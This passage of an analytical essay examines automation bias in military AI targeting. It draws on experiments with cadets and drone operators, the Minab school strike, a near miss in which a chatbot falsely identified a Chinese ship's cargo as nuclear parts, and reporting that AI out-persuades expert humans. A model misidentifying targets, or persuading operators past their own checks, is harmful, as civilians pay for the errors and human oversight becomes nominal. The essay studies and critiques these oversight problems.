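The experiments by Holbrook and colleagues and by Horowitz and Kahn spread the aid's mistakes at random, whereas a real system is more likely to fail repeatedly on the same kind of case. The foreword to Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues' *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), co-written by the retired US general Jack Shanahan, concludes from the Pentagon's early use of AI that algorithms fail where the data are dirtiest, testing is weakest and the stakes are highest. In simulated trials by the evaluation company Vals, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target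 69 to 72% of the time, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Vals did not test Maven or the people who use it, but the result illustrates how an aid with a good overall record could still be wrong most of the time about one kind of building.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor says it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to the press, and media reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Nearly nine months later, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of US reporting, says preliminary findings pointed to old coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency.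 The school building had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017.

If that account is right, the mistake began in a database, and an operator who checked the target against the same database would have found nothing wrong. In the experiments, people could rely on their own memory or eyesight. To show that Minab involved automation bias in the sense used there, investigators would have to establish that an AI recommended the school as a target and that someone approved it despite having evidence against it.

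### More reviewers, and what they learn afterwards

Participants decided alone, whereas several people usually review a real recommendation. If three people each independently caught 34% of the 50 errors in the example, about 14 would remain. But if all three read the same summary, the second and third might miss everything the first missed.

In a near miss in the spring of 2026, the US military began acting on an AI's error before officials caught it. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military then began planning an operation, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Citing their sources, Israel National News' *AI-generated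 false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* adds that the analyst had used AI a second time to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and that aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake.

The extra reviewers prevented a disaster, but only at the last moment, and the report's format may have made their task harder. Every participant in the drone and aircraft experiments knew what kind of adviser they had, while the officials in this case learned only late that a chatbot had produced the intelligence. People can't adjust their trust in an AI if they don't know they are reading its output. Kahn and colleagues leave experiments with teams to future research.

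Feedback might teach operators when to doubt a system, but military feedback has gaps. According to A News, Maven also analyses the results of strikes. This analysis can show that a missile hit the intended building without showing that the building was a legitimate target. Holbrook and colleagues note that feedback is also distorted when a military assumes that the people it killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. Operators would then see many apparent successes and few failures, and their trust in the system would probably grow. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision.

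### Training, stress and the reluctance to kill

Training probably reduces reliance on wrong advice. West Point cadets followed it less than half as often as comparable civilians did, though their skill at the task may explain much of the difference. Skill does not fully prevent such reliance, as the experienced radiologists' mistakes with mammograms showed.

The effect of stress is harder to predict. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people in combat might trust machines more, because mental strain makes it harder to stop thinking of a machine as a person and danger makes people want to bond with their teammates. They did not test this, and they concede that their task was not particularly stressful. But the crew of the *Vincennes*, under extreme stress, overrode a system that was right.

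Operators will probably be more reluctant to accept advice to strike when the deaths are real. Even in simulation, the drone participants resisted such advice somewhat more than advice to hold back, and the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were most averse to the algorithm when a strike would cause high collateral damage. This reluctance would not protect against a system that wrongly classifies an enemy as harmless.

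### Advice that can argue

The robot in the drone experiment chose from a fixed set of lines, and respondents in the aircraft experiment read a sentence or two. But military staff can now question Maven in ordinary language, according to Newsmax. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

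An AI aid that can give reasons for its advice might persuade more people than the robot in the experiments did. It might also persuade fewer, because an officer could ask for the evidence and find it weak. Researchers would have to test this with targeting decisions, where the person being advised has professional training and can sometimes check the facts.

### What officers do and what they say

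Few researchers have measured how serving officers respond to wrong advice. Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which people judged imaginary cases whose features were varied at random to show which ones mattered to them. The experiment measured the trust people expressed, so it cannot show whether they would give up a right answer when a machine contradicted them. Kahn and colleagues conclude from this study and an earlier one of cadets, by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, that some military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how armies should use and oversee it.

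Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who tended to favour safety over speed in AI development. Their answers are also opinions, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. The cadets who worked with a robot for three months often said they distrusted its morals, yet they changed their answers about as often as cadets with a human assistant.

The US Air Force has run human-machine teaming trials in battle management, which its 505th Command and Control Wing described in 2026. Kahn and colleagues cite that account as an example of militaries adopting AI. Trials like these would help show how far officers defer to AI if the organisers included some wrong recommendations and counted how many the officers accepted. Measuring planning speed or the average quality of plans would not show this.

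Kahn and colleagues call their results the "first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". The Australian researchers also showed officer cadets false labels, but found no significant effect. Both groups tested cadets. The Israeli study came closer to practice by using military personnel and a replica of a targeting system, but a replica cannot reproduce the pressures of war.

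### The experiments in the debate on human control

Military leaders often answer worries about AI by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that they distinguish AI that supports finding and striking targets from AI that controls the process. The drone experiments give good reason to doubt that this distinction is enough. Participants also had the final decision, and the robot told them so, but they still reversed their answers in most disagreements with it. This shows that a person can keep formal authority while a machine largely determines the outcome, though not how often this happens in war.

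Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security". She does not conclude that people should always have more control. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. One of CNN's sources, quoted by Israel National News, complained that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties.

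By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), under which states should train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft text by the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" this bias. The declaration predates the published drone study, so it cannot be based on those results. General duties like these require only evidence that automation bias can occur, which aviation researchers had provided long before. A rule limiting how many targets one operator may review in an hour would need to be based on error rates from realistic trials.

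Some of the researchers' conclusions go further than their data. Holbrook and colleagues write that the loss of accuracy in their experiments has "disquieting implications" for military and police use of AI. But that loss came from random advice, and participants' willingness to switch would have improved accuracy if the robot had been reliable. The researchers accept that making AI more reliable is a sound answer in narrow tasks where it can clearly outperform people, but doubt that it will work where a decision depends on understanding the whole situation.

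Kahn and colleagues draw more hopeful conclusions than their results support. They take the results as initial evidence that people with training can use military AI "in a safe and effective way", although they did not test any training. They also suggest that the desire to adopt AI will not necessarily lead militaries to use flawed systems, but an experiment in which cadets identify aircraft is not evidence about which systems an army will buy.

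Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures might instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a danger their experiment could not measure. The fault would then lie with the commanders who wrote the procedures rather than the operators, and they believe this distinction matters for Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. Early reports described operators who had only seconds to decide on each target, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. An operator who approves a wrong target under such rules may be following orders. Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments had no orders to follow, so their choices cannot show how often that happens.
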